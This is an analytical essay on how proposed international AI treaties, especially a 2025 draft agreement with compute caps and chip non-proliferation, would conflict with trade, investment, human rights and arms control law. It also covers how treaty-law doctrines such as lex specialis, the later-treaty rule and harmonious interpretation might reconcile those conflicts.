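# How an AI treaty would conflict with trade, data protection, human rights and arms control law

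## The draft treaties, the existing regimes and what counts as a conflict

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or supervises the development of advanced artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, no such treaty is in force. Researchers and campaigners have written many proposals, a few of them as full legal texts. In mid-2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) could draw only on those proposals and on analogies to nuclear and environmental treaties. States have signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, but it does not limit what anyone may build.

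An AI treaty would add to the more than 50,000 treaties that states had registered with the United Nations by 2006, according to *Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006). Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish jurist, wrote the study for the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that works on clarifying and codifying international law. No world legislature keeps these treaties consistent. Trade officials negotiate trade treaties and human rights lawyers negotiate human rights treaties, often with separate courts or committees to apply them. Lawyers call the result fragmentation, meaning that international law has split into specialised fields that develop separately and may contradict each other.

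AI proposals quickly run into this problem. For example, a trade lawyer would treat a ban on selling computer chips to outsiders as an export restriction, even though its drafters see it as a safety measure.

### Families of proposals

Most proposals regulate computation. Developers train an AI model by running arithmetic over large amounts of data, adjusting the model's internal settings, called parameters, until they give good results. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. More operations tend to produce a more capable model. The chips that perform these operations are physical objects, so inspectors can count them more easily than ideas or data.

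A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations used to train an AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, would ban systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21, with a yearly conference in Geneva to review the ban's threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared other proposals and found first thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

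A conditional treaty would let development continue past the line if the developer passes inspection. In the version Scholefield and colleagues recommend, auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause the work if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Chip non-proliferation borrows from nuclear law, where suppliers withhold sensitive material and equipment from states that do not accept safeguards. Members would trade AI chips among themselves under supervision and keep them from everyone else. The approach depends on a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them.

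In a framework convention, states first agree only on general aims and institutions and add detailed protocols later, as they did for the ozone layer with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a framework convention for AI, and José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined the prospects for another. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls more loosely for a framework centred on the United Nations.

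### The 2025 draft agreement

A draft treaty is most useful for finding legal conflicts when it spells out its obligations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this in fifteen articles with commentary, which combine a compute cap with chip non-proliferation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Their draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades, and defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

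The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. A treaty body of technical staff would run the system under the Council. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. They offer the text as an illustration and expect negotiators to divide its contents among several agreements, as states did for nuclear weapons.

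Article IV bars anyone in a member state from training a new model with more than 10^24 operations or running more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. Existing models include every model made before the agreement takes effect. Any training run above 10^22 operations needs prior approval. The treaty body can make exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

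The draft's unit of hardware is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic rate, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10^24 in under three hours. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft's ceiling is below what companies had already used for training when Scher and colleagues wrote.

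Almost every operative article reaches into an area where states already have obligations.

| Article | Main demands | Existing law it touches |
|---|---|---|
| I | Members ban superintelligence at home and assist, or at least do not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent it in non-parties | Law of treaties: a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined |
| IV | Training limits of 10^24, 10^23 and 10^22 operations; disclosure of all training code and data for runs that need approval; written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Trade secret rules, investment treaties, data protection law |
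| V | All chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into declared facilities within 120 days; members register them and update the register every 90 days | Investment treaties, which protect foreign owners' property |
| VI | Presumed denial of sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties; possible limits on yearly chip production | World Trade Organization (WTO) law |
| VII | Continuous checks on chip use, with inspectors, cameras and possibly remote switches that disable chips | Trade secret rules, investment treaties, data protection law |
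| VIII | Bans on research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, including funding, teaching and publishing it | Human rights law: free expression and scientific freedom |
| IX | Penalties for researchers; possible interviews by American and Chinese officials, employment monitoring and auditors inside selected organisations | Human rights law: privacy and the right to work; data protection law |
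| X | Challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours; satellite and cyber monitoring; asylum for whistleblowers | Arms control law, trade secret rules, refugee law |
| XI | The Executive Council rules on violations and may require a member to give up hardware or call for sanctions | WTO law and the dispute procedures of other treaties |
| XII | "Protective Actions" against members and non-parties alike, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware | UN Charter rules on force and self-defence |
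| XIII | The treaty body may test models trained within the limits and publish detailed results if that may reduce the risk of extinction | Trade secret rules |
| XIV | The Executive Council alone can amend the agreement for all members | Law of treaties: consent to new obligations |
| XV | A state may leave with 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its covered chip clusters, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions | Law of treaties, investment treaties, UN Charter |

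Article VI covers more than AI chips. Members would also need the treaty body's authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre processes since about 2011, so the ordinary electronics trade with non-parties would also need the body's authorisation.

Taiwan also complicates the division between members and non-members, because it produces most of the world's AI chips but its political status makes ordinary accession difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections. Taiwan already has a comparable arrangement for nuclear safeguards with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, though it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

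Article VIII does not restrict research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general capabilities. The treaty body can change which research is prohibited, however, and its Director-General can do so immediately, for thirty days, when delay would pose a security risk. A lawful research topic could therefore become prohibited before any state had voted on the change.

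None of the fifteen articles settles how the agreement relates to other treaties. The conclusions that Koskenniemi drafted to accompany the 2006 study advise states to address this in the text of any new treaty that might conflict with an older one. A provision that does this, called a conflict clause, makes the treaty either yield to other agreements or prevail over them.

Two passages in the draft come close to addressing conflicts with other law. Under Article X, members are to use satellites and other intelligence "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Article XII bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. A government could not use either passage to decide what to do if its duty under Article VI contradicted a duty under trade law.

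The commentary does not make up for the missing clause. It discusses American constitutional law twice, on compensation for seized property and on free speech about nuclear secrets. It mentions the WTO only in a single footnote, as an example of how a new agreement can replace an old one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the disclaimer: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law." The missing clause may well be an oversight, so it should not count as evidence that the drafters wanted their agreement to override all other law or to yield to it.

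The companion version on the website also shows how much the legal conflicts depend on drafting choices. Its treaty body keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the later article by Scher and colleagues, the body routinely passes that information to the United States and China, which gives a company with trade secrets much more to object to. But the website version is more intrusive towards researchers, because it allows monitoring of their "employment status and whereabouts", while the article leaves out whereabouts.

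### Regimes and regime complexes

The right-hand column of the table lists regimes, which are sets of rules and institutions that each govern one area of international life, such as trade or human rights. Koskenniemi also uses the term for narrower sets of rules, such as those on a single river or weapon. Some regimes have special rules for responding to a breach. The 2025 draft would create its own regime, since it governs one subject and Articles XI and XII set out particular responses to violations.

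Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for several regimes that partly overlap on one subject and have no agreed ranking. An AI chip would fall within one, because it is a traded good under WTO law, is often a foreign investor's property under an investment treaty, and would become a controlled item under the 2025 draft. Each regime has its own purpose, and officials in one have no general authority over officials in another.

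Two rules can overlap without conflicting. Both can apply to the same chip and be easy to obey together, or one can help to explain what the other means. Koskenniemi reserves "conflict" for two valid and applicable norms that point to incompatible decisions, so that somebody has to choose between them. A norm is "valid" if it covers the facts and "applicable" if it binds the state in question. Applicability matters a great deal for a treaty that some states have not joined, because non-parties have no duties under it.

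### Two tests of conflict

Lawyers disagree about how incompatible two rules must be to count as conflicting, but every definition covers a case in which a state cannot obey both. For example, a firm in a member of the AI treaty might want to ship a thousand AI chips to a buyer in a non-party. Both states belong to the WTO. If WTO law obliges the exporting state to allow the shipment, but Article VI of the treaty obliges it to stop the shipment because the treaty body has refused to authorise it, the state cannot obey both rules.

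Few other cases meet the narrow test. *Fragmentation Can of Worms* (2008), a trade law blog post that set out to collect real examples, counts a conflict only where one treaty requires an act that another prohibits, and excludes cases where an exception in one treaty allows compliance with the other. The second condition could rule out the chip example. WTO agreements contain a security exception, which lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. If the exception covers the refusal to ship, the exporting state complies with both treaties and there is no conflict.

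If the AI treaty only permitted its members to block chip sales to non-members, the exporting state could comply with both treaties by allowing the sales. There would be no conflict on the narrow test, but there would be one on the broad test, because WTO law forbids what the AI treaty permits.

Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, argues for the broad test for a practical reason. International law has rules for resolving conflicts between norms, such as giving priority to the more specific rule or the later treaty, but they apply only once somebody has found a conflict. If a clash between a permission and a prohibition does not count as a conflict, these rules cannot give the permission priority, and the prohibition applies by default. States could then negotiate a right to restrict chip exports and find that an older, more general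 trade rule had made it useless.

The narrow test is the traditional one, but it leaves out too much for an AI treaty. A symposium post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, traces the test to lawyers' presumption against conflict and identifies the 1953 definition by Wilfred Jenks, a British jurist, as the one they cite most. The presumption is reasonable, because governments seldom mean to contradict their own promises. The broad test can find too many conflicts if lawyers apply it freely, because almost every treaty forbids something that some other rule allows.

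The clearest case is Article XII, under which a member "may" take Protective Actions but is never required to strike. A state can therefore obey both Article XII and the UN Charter's ban on force by never attacking anyone, so under the narrow test there is no conflict, even though this is the most alarming article of the draft. Article VI is closer to a command, but the treaty body can authorise individual sales, so whether the article conflicts with a state's existing obligations may depend on how that body uses its discretion.

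In the chip example, the buyer's government faces no conflict, because the AI treaty does not bind it and its WTO rights are unchanged. The exporting state, however, has incompatible obligations to different partners. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has rules for this situation.

### Gaps

There is a gap, rather than a conflict, when no existing rule covers a matter or no body has the authority to decide it. The asylum provision in Article X is an example of a missing rule. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and Scher and colleagues think states may have to amend or supplement it to make sure that AI whistleblowers qualify. The Convention does not forbid governments from sheltering whistleblowers, but it may not require them to, and a new treaty could add that duty without contradicting anything.

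The numerical limits in Article IV are also unlikely to create a conflict themselves, because no treaty in force gives anyone a specific right to train a model with 10^25 operations or limits them to fewer. Enforcement is more likely to create one, because it involves steps such as handing training code to foreign inspectors.

Missing rules are also less common than they look, because general international law applies wherever a specialised regime has no rule on a point. The lack of an independent body to settle disputes is harder to fix. Koskenniemi recommends that when treaties from different regimes collide and negotiation fails, the dispute should go to a body independent of both. No such body is available for the chip sale. A WTO panel belongs to the trade regime, and the Executive Council belongs to the AI treaty and would begin with two members, the United States and China. Only parties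 can bring a complaint to that council under Article XI, so the state whose buyer lost the chips, which is not a party, could not bring one.

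## The case that ordinary treaty law can reconcile the rules

When a treaty has no clause on its relation to other treaties, general international law supplies default rules. The 2006 fragmentation study argues that these rules are adequate for most purposes. It treats fragmentation as a natural result of international law's growth, which lawyers can manage with existing techniques.

The International Law Commission's work on fragmentation began amid greater anxiety. *International Law as a System* (Wood, 2026) recounts that in 2000 Gilbert Guillaume, President of the International Court of Justice, warned the UN General Assembly's legal committee that the growing number of international courts could encourage forum shopping and produce contradictory rulings. Michael Wood is a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office and sat on the Commission from 2008 to 2022. The original proposal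 for the topic referred to the "risks" of fragmentation, but by 2002 the Commission had changed this to "difficulties arising from the diversification and expansion of international law". The group, chaired by Bruno Simma and then by Koskenniemi, aimed to give judges and practitioners a "toolbox".

In 2006 the International Law Commission's study group on fragmentation adopted 42 conclusions. They rest on the idea that new fields of law arise for specific reasons. Trade law grew out of the gains from trade, and environmental law out of concern for the environment. States often write new rules because they want to depart from older ones, so contradictions between fields reflect real differences of interest rather than technical mistakes. The fields hold together because nearly all of them get their binding force from treaties, which the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* governs.

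The rules on competing treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply to an AI treaty too. A government that demanded compliance with a compute cap would be relying on Article 26 of the Convention, the basic rule that treaties bind their parties, so it could hardly dismiss the Convention's rules on competing treaties. The United States, which would lead the coalition in the 2025 draft, has never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states through their general practice.

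The conclusions are not law. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2902nd meeting* (2006), Koskenniemi told the other members that the conclusions "were not in the nature of norms". The Commission and the General Assembly took note of them but did not adopt them as their own. The conclusions' authority depends on the Convention and the court decisions they restate.

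### Reading two rules together

Under conclusion 2, a lawyer who finds two rules covering the same situation first asks how they are related. In a relationship of interpretation, one rule helps to apply, clarify, update or modify the other, and both apply together. In a relationship of conflict, someone has to choose between them.

Suppose an AI treaty requires its members to make researchers available for interviews but does not set a procedure. A human rights treaty protects those researchers' privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. These protections can supply the missing procedure, and a government that arranges interviews in line with them complies with both treaties. If the AI treaty instead required researchers to answer every question, including questions about their own crimes, no procedure could satisfy both treaties.

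Under Conclusion 4, on harmonious interpretation, when several rules bear on one issue, lawyers should read them "to the extent possible" as a single set of compatible obligations. The presumption dates back to at least 1957, when the International Court of Justice held that a government's text should in principle be read as intended to comply with existing law.

The words "to the extent possible" matter for Article VI of the 2025 draft agreement, under which the treaty body normally refuses sales of AI chips to non-parties. The body could consider its members' trade obligations when deciding on, for example, a shipment of older chips for washing machines. But reading the presumption of refusal as a duty to approve would reverse what the article says.

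Article 31(3)(c) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) makes part of this practice compulsory. Anyone interpreting a treaty must also consider other relevant international rules that apply between its parties. Koskenniemi's group called the article's aim "systemic integration" and drew two presumptions from it. The first is that the parties intend customary law and general principles to answer questions the treaty leaves open. The second is that they do not intend to contradict generally recognised principles.

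These presumptions can affect the result of a case. A 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran contained a clause allowing measures to protect essential security interests. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice interpreted that clause in light of the general law on the use of force. A judge could read the enforcement articles of an AI treaty the same way.

Later developments can also affect how a treaty is interpreted, especially where it uses open or evolving terms. An 1839 treaty gave Belgium a right of transit to Germany across Dutch territory, and in 2005 an arbitral tribunal decided that this right extended to modernising the railway. AI hardware changes much faster than railways, so negotiators who wanted a fixed meaning for "AI chip" would have to say so in the treaty.

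Article 31(3)(c) works less well when the treaties have different members, because the outside rule has to apply "in the relations between the parties". Customary law usually meets that condition. Another treaty clearly does if all the parties to the AI treaty have joined it. If only some have, the conclusions allow it a smaller role, for instance as evidence of how the parties understood a term.

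### When one rule has to give way

Where interpretation cannot reconcile two rules on the same matter, the specific-rule principle gives priority to the more specific one. Conclusion 7 justifies this on the grounds that a specific rule usually fits the circumstances better, often gives a fairer result, and often better reflects what the states wanted.

A specific rule can fill in the content of a general one without replacing it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. An AI treaty's inspection rules might likewise specify which intrusions on the general right to privacy are justified.

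Conclusion 10 limits the principle. The general rule may prevail if its nature or the parties' intentions require it. It may also prevail if the specific rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose, harm third parties who benefit from that rule, or upset the balance of rights and obligations in the general law. A ban on sales to outsiders falls under the last two exceptions, because it removes a benefit from states that never agreed to give it up.

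It can also be hard to tell which rule is more specific. A lawyer defending a refusal to ship chips would point out that the AI treaty deals with one product, while WTO law covers all goods. The buyer's lawyer could answer that WTO law has detailed rules on export restrictions, the measure in dispute. Under Conclusion 6, even the choice between applying the more specific rule and applying the later one depends on context.

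The later-treaty rule in Article 30 of the Vienna Convention gives priority by date. Under Article 30(3), if all the parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later. This rule is a fallback. *Successive Treaties*, a textbook chapter by a former British government lawyer, places it after any express provision, interpretation, and Article 59, under which a later treaty between all the same parties can end or suspend the earlier one altogether.

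The Study Group thought the later-treaty rule was strongest between treaties with similar aims or linked institutions, such as a convention and its protocol. It did not think the newer treaty should necessarily be presumed to prevail when the two came from different regimes. A government therefore could not rely on the date alone to put an AI treaty above WTO law. In its conclusions, the Study Group said states in that position should seek mutual accommodation without undermining the rights of other treaty parties.

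Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some members of a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty provides for this. They may also do so if the treaty does not forbid it, provided that the change leaves the other members' rights and duties intact and does not depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. They must normally notify the other members. Two WTO members might use Article 41 to limit the chip trade between themselves, if WTO law permits it, but they could not use it to cut off a third member, because the article expressly protects that member's rights.

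A few rules outrank treaties altogether. Article 53 makes a treaty void if, when states conclude it, it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which the international community as a whole accepts no exceptions. The conclusions list the most common examples, including the bans on aggression, slavery, genocide and torture and the basic rules of armed conflict. (The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties, under its Article 103, but without making them void.)

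Invalidity under Article 53 applies to the whole treaty, because Article 44(5) does not let the parties save the rest. If Article XII of the 2025 draft authorised aggression, the compute limits would be void too. Lawyers would therefore have good reason to try conclusion 42 first, under which they interpret the lower rule, where possible, consistently with the higher one. Article XII refers to self-defence, which gives them some basis for such a reading. Peremptory norms would be much less use to a company worried about its trade secrets or a state that wanted to buy chips, since no norm on the list protects either interest.

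Under conclusion 16, general law takes over if a specialised regime has no reasonable prospect of achieving its aims, for example because a key member withdraws or members persistently break the rules. The 2025 draft gives both the United States and China a veto, so deadlock is an obvious danger. If deadlock made the regime fail, general law would still govern relations between the members, but it contains no compute cap to replace the treaty's.

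### Two members and an outsider

The hardest case for these tools is the chip sale. States A and B belong to both the WTO and an AI treaty, while state C belongs only to the WTO. A buyer in C orders a thousand H100s, worth about $31 million at the 2025 price, from a firm in A. In this example, WTO law obliges A to allow the sale and no exception applies, but the AI treaty, concluded later, obliges A to stop it.

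Article 30 covers only treaties "relating to the same subject matter", which the Convention does not define. A narrow reading would exclude this case, since one treaty is about trade and the other about safety. That would not help A, because both treaties would still bind it under Article 26. On a broader reading, the two treaties relate to the same subject matter whenever they lead to different results for the same shipment.

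C has not joined the later treaty, so Article 30(4) applies instead of Article 30(3). Article 30(4) treats A's relations with B and with C separately.

- Between A and B, which have joined both treaties, the later one prevails. WTO law applies only where it is compatible with the AI treaty. A owes B a refusal to sell.
- Between A and C, the treaty that both have joined governs. That is the WTO agreement, so A owes C permission for the sale.

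A cannot use the AI treaty as a defence against C, because under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. For the same reason, C's WTO rights do not release A from its promise to B. Each of A's partners can insist on its own treaty, but A cannot both allow and stop the same shipment.

The Convention does not specify which promise A should keep. Conclusion 25 states that no general rule can answer this, and Koskenniemi repeated the point when presenting the conclusions to the International Law Commission. Under Article 30(5), the division of obligations does not settle whether A is responsible for concluding or applying a treaty that is incompatible with its duties to another state.

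If A blocks the sale, it breaches its obligation to C. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* lists the ordinary consequences of a breach in the context of climate change: a duty to stop, guarantees against repetition, and reparation. WTO law has its own procedures for pursuing such a claim. Compensation would not release A from its obligation, so the same problem would return with C's next order.

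If A allows the sale, it wrongs B, and money is a poor remedy because B wanted the chips kept out of C and A may be unable to get them back. A would still owe reparation, but B might care more about its right to respond under Article 60, which applies to material breaches, including violations of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. The other parties may also unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty.

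Article 60 also lets any other party suspend a treaty with respect to itself if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. An AI treaty could well fit this description, since its members would hold back partly because the others did. A single sale of a thousand chips might not be serious enough, but a policy of allowing such sales probably would be. A treaty can replace these rules with its own, and Articles XI and XII of the 2025 draft would at least partly do so.

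A government in A's position might therefore break its WTO obligation to C, since a trade dispute over $31 million would do less harm than the collapse of the AI treaty. A small economy that depended on trade with C might decide the opposite. A can lawfully avoid breaching either obligation only if the states concerned agree on something else. C could waive its claim, perhaps in return for computing time in a supervised data centre in A. Or C could join the AI treaty. If every other WTO member had joined too, Article 30(3) would apply, and the WTO obligation would no longer bind A where it was incompatible with the AI treaty.

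### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice had to consider whether one group of treaties displaces the rest of international law when, in July 2025, it gave the General Assembly the opinion it had requested on states' climate change obligations. The opinion is not binding, but the judges adopted it unanimously.

Several large emitters wanted the Court to consider only the climate treaties. Lang and Koecke's *Rising to the Occasion* names the United States, Japan and Russia. *Harmonizing Sources, Hardening Duties* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by Vanuatu's lead counsel in the case, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, adds Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Australia. These states argued that the climate treaties were a carefully negotiated compromise and so took priority, as the more specific law, over customary duties and other treaties.

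The Court began with harmonious interpretation, citing conclusion 4. It then took a test from the Commission's earlier work on state responsibility. Under that test, a specific rule displaces a general one only if both deal with the same subject and there is either an actual inconsistency between them or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other.

The judges found no contradiction between the climate treaties and other international law, and no intention to exclude that law. The preambles of the 1992 climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement refer to other international rules, and nothing in the treaties' purpose contradicts those rules. Careful negotiation did not prove that the states intended to exclude other law, because they knew what other law existed and could have said that they wanted to displace it.

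McMenamin (2025) connects the Court's wide view of the applicable law to its finding that a state may act unlawfully through the production of fossil fuels as well as their consumption. The Court might have given a much narrower answer if it had accepted the emitters' argument.

A government that claimed an AI treaty had displaced human rights law or trade law would face the same test. The 2025 draft contains little evidence of an intention to displace either. It has no clause that excludes other law, and although it is long and detailed, so are the climate treaties. Its reference to international law in Article X suggests that the drafters expected general law to continue to apply.

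Inconsistency would be much easier to show for an AI treaty. The Paris Agreement lets each state set its own contribution, so a state can usually comply with both the agreement and a customary duty to prevent environmental harm by doing more. The 2025 draft contains orders to refuse sales, open data centres and stop research. A state cannot comply with both a duty to refuse a sale and a duty to allow it. The climate opinion is therefore good evidence that an AI treaty would not displace general law entirely, but only weak evidence that harmonious interpretation would remove the treaty's particular conflicts. The Court did not apply this method to trade or investment law, which it mentioned only as fields that might be relevant in some circumstances.

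Even in the climate case, some lawyers doubt that the two bodies of law stayed equal. The Court said that a state which complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties probably also complies, in substance, with its customary duties. The legal scholar Mario Prost called this "lex specialis by another name". Lang and Koecke reply that a presumption of compliance does not displace the customary duties, because another state can rebut it. An AI treaty could lead to the same argument. A member that kept to the compute cap might say it had done enough to prevent AI from harming other states, and a state that was harmed anyway would want to show otherwise.

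### Who would apply the tools

The Commission left aside the question of which institution decides, because it thought the institutions themselves could deal with it best. For an AI treaty this is a serious omission, because almost every tool calls for judgement. A WTO panel and the treaty body could both apply conclusion 4 in good faith and disagree about how broadly Article VI can be read. Wood describes two unsuccessful proposals from around 2000 to put the International Court of Justice in charge. One would have let other tribunals ask it for advisory opinions, and the other would have made it a court of appeal.

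Defenders of ordinary treaty law can reply that a tribunal with jurisdiction over claims under only one treaty may still apply other international law when deciding them. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006) welcomed the study for confirming this distinction between jurisdiction and applicable law, though how far WTO panels apply other international law is disputed. The distinction makes it less likely that each institution will ignore everything outside its own field. But B and C would still take their complaints to different places, and no ruling in one would bind the other.

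The Study Group advised looking for an independent decision-maker. Alain Pellet, a French member of the Commission, told the meeting that the sentence containing this advice was incomprehensible and that Koskenniemi's explanation had only added to the confusion. The advice is sensible if the states can agree on a neutral body, but it does not give C a way to bring A and B before one.

Another objection is that the tools fail when the two treaties have different parties. The Study Group conceded this in conclusion 25, though its members could fairly have answered that no legal technique can make a state give up rights through a treaty it refused to sign. This limit protects C, and it also protects A when other states make treaties without it. A can also use the rules to work out whom it will have to compensate, which may encourage it to negotiate before it signs. Still, the tools suit an AI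 treaty especially badly, because chip non-proliferation is aimed at states that stay out. They would work better on matters between members, such as how inspectors handle members' confidential data.

Two governments can release each other from a trade obligation, but this is harder with human rights treaties because they benefit people who take no part in the negotiations. In its 2002 admissibility decision in *Slivenko v. Latvia*, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let an earlier treaty between Latvia and Russia limit the application of the European Convention on Human Rights. The conclusions cite the decision as a rare example of a court dealing with such a conflict. A government in Europe could expect a similar ruling if it argued that an AI agreement had reduced its researchers' rights.

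The deepest disagreement is about whether these choices are legal questions at all. In a 2002 article subtitled *Postmodern Anxieties*, which the conclusions cite, Koskenniemi and Päivi Leino treated fragmentation as a matter of competing political preferences rather than a technical fault. On that view, somebody must decide on other grounds how much trade or scientific freedom to give up for protection against dangerous AI, and a rule of priority can only put that decision into effect.

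The Commission's debate supports them. Constantin Economides wanted the conclusions to encourage "positive" fragmentation, which strengthens an existing rule, and to discourage "negative" fragmentation, which weakens it. He withdrew the proposal after several members resisted changing a report they had already agreed on. Pellet then praised the Study Group for staying neutral, because any such distinction was "necessarily subjective and essentially political". A chip embargo, for example, weakens the rules on open trade, but its supporters would say it strengthens the duty of states to protect their people.

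The conclusions openly attribute fragmentation to the different preferences of a plural world and claim only to offer a professional way of handling it. That has some value even when the underlying choice is political. A government explaining why one rule is more specific, or why an outsider's rights do not suffer, must give reasons that other governments can examine and reject. Wood also thinks the original alarm has proved exaggerated, since international law has not split into isolated compartments and its courts regularly borrow from one another.

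Wood is nonetheless wary of treating "systemic integration" as a general principle. Article 31(3)(c) is one element in interpreting treaties, and Wood thinks a broad principle built on it could give judges too much discretion and extend obligations beyond what states have accepted. The Court avoided the term "systemic integration" in its climate opinion. Governments negotiating an AI treaty may share Wood's worry. They would be negotiating exact numbers of chips and operations, and a court that read in duties from other international law could change what they had agreed to after they signed.

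## The case for an AI treaty that overrides other agreements

Negotiators could write into an AI treaty that it prevails wherever it conflicts with another agreement, rather than leave judges to decide how it fits with other law. The argument for doing so is the scale of the possible harm. If one unsupervised project anywhere could end in catastrophe, a trade rule that forces a chip sale, or a privacy rule that keeps inspectors out of a data centre, could do far more damage than it prevents.

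### Why one exception might matter

Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", because they rate one superintelligence as about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty can still be worth having even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons, because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Miotti similarly describes the risks from AI as at least as severe as those from nuclear war or uncontrolled pandemics.

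On this view, a halt has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Exceptions could also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If bans on research failed to slow that trend, 1,000 chips sold under a trade exception could do training five years later that would have taken about 243,000 chips at the time of the sale.

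How far this justifies overriding other law depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. A government that put the risk at one in a million would have much less reason to give up its trade rights.

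Even if one accepts the higher figures, the argument does not cover every article of the 2025 draft. The draft's thresholds include a deliberate safety margin. Models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far appeared innocuous, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10^24 ceiling. A company that failed to report a run just above 10^22 operations would break the rules without endangering anyone. The case for priority is therefore much stronger for large training runs and bulk chip transfers than for the related reporting duties.

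### The case for and against a central body

If an AI treaty prevailed over other agreements, someone would have to interpret it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to examine whether one global institution should handle a set of AI issues. The paper is about institutions rather than legal rank. Creating a single institution would not settle a treaty's rank, because that institution could administer a treaty that yields to others. A treaty can also include a priority clause without creating an institution.

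Proponents' best argument for a central body is its political weight. No single authority manages the hundreds of environmental treaties, and some have worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. States took decades to correct this through the Kigali Amendment. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Negotiators of an AI treaty might likewise leave out chip controls, even without a court challenge.

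The WTO gained that influence without a clause ranking its agreements above environmental treaties. Governments feared its rules because other members could enforce them. An AI treaty might benefit as much from an effective dispute procedure as from a clause giving it priority over other agreements.

A central body would also be cheaper to run and easier to join. Poorer states and civil society groups cannot send delegates to every meeting, and separate organisations would have to compete for the same few machine learning experts. A central body could also deter forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues describe how developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN development body and eventually into the WTO, despite protests from developing ones. A government that disliked a compute cap would find such a move harder if only one institution could change the cap. But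 Cihon and colleagues do not think forum shopping is always harmful, since campaigners obtained a ban on landmines by leaving a stalled forum for a new one.

The main argument against centralisation is that negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to be especially slow when a few states hold most of a technology and companies know more about it than governments do, as with AI. According to Scher and colleagues, AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions in five years, less time than the Uruguay Round took.

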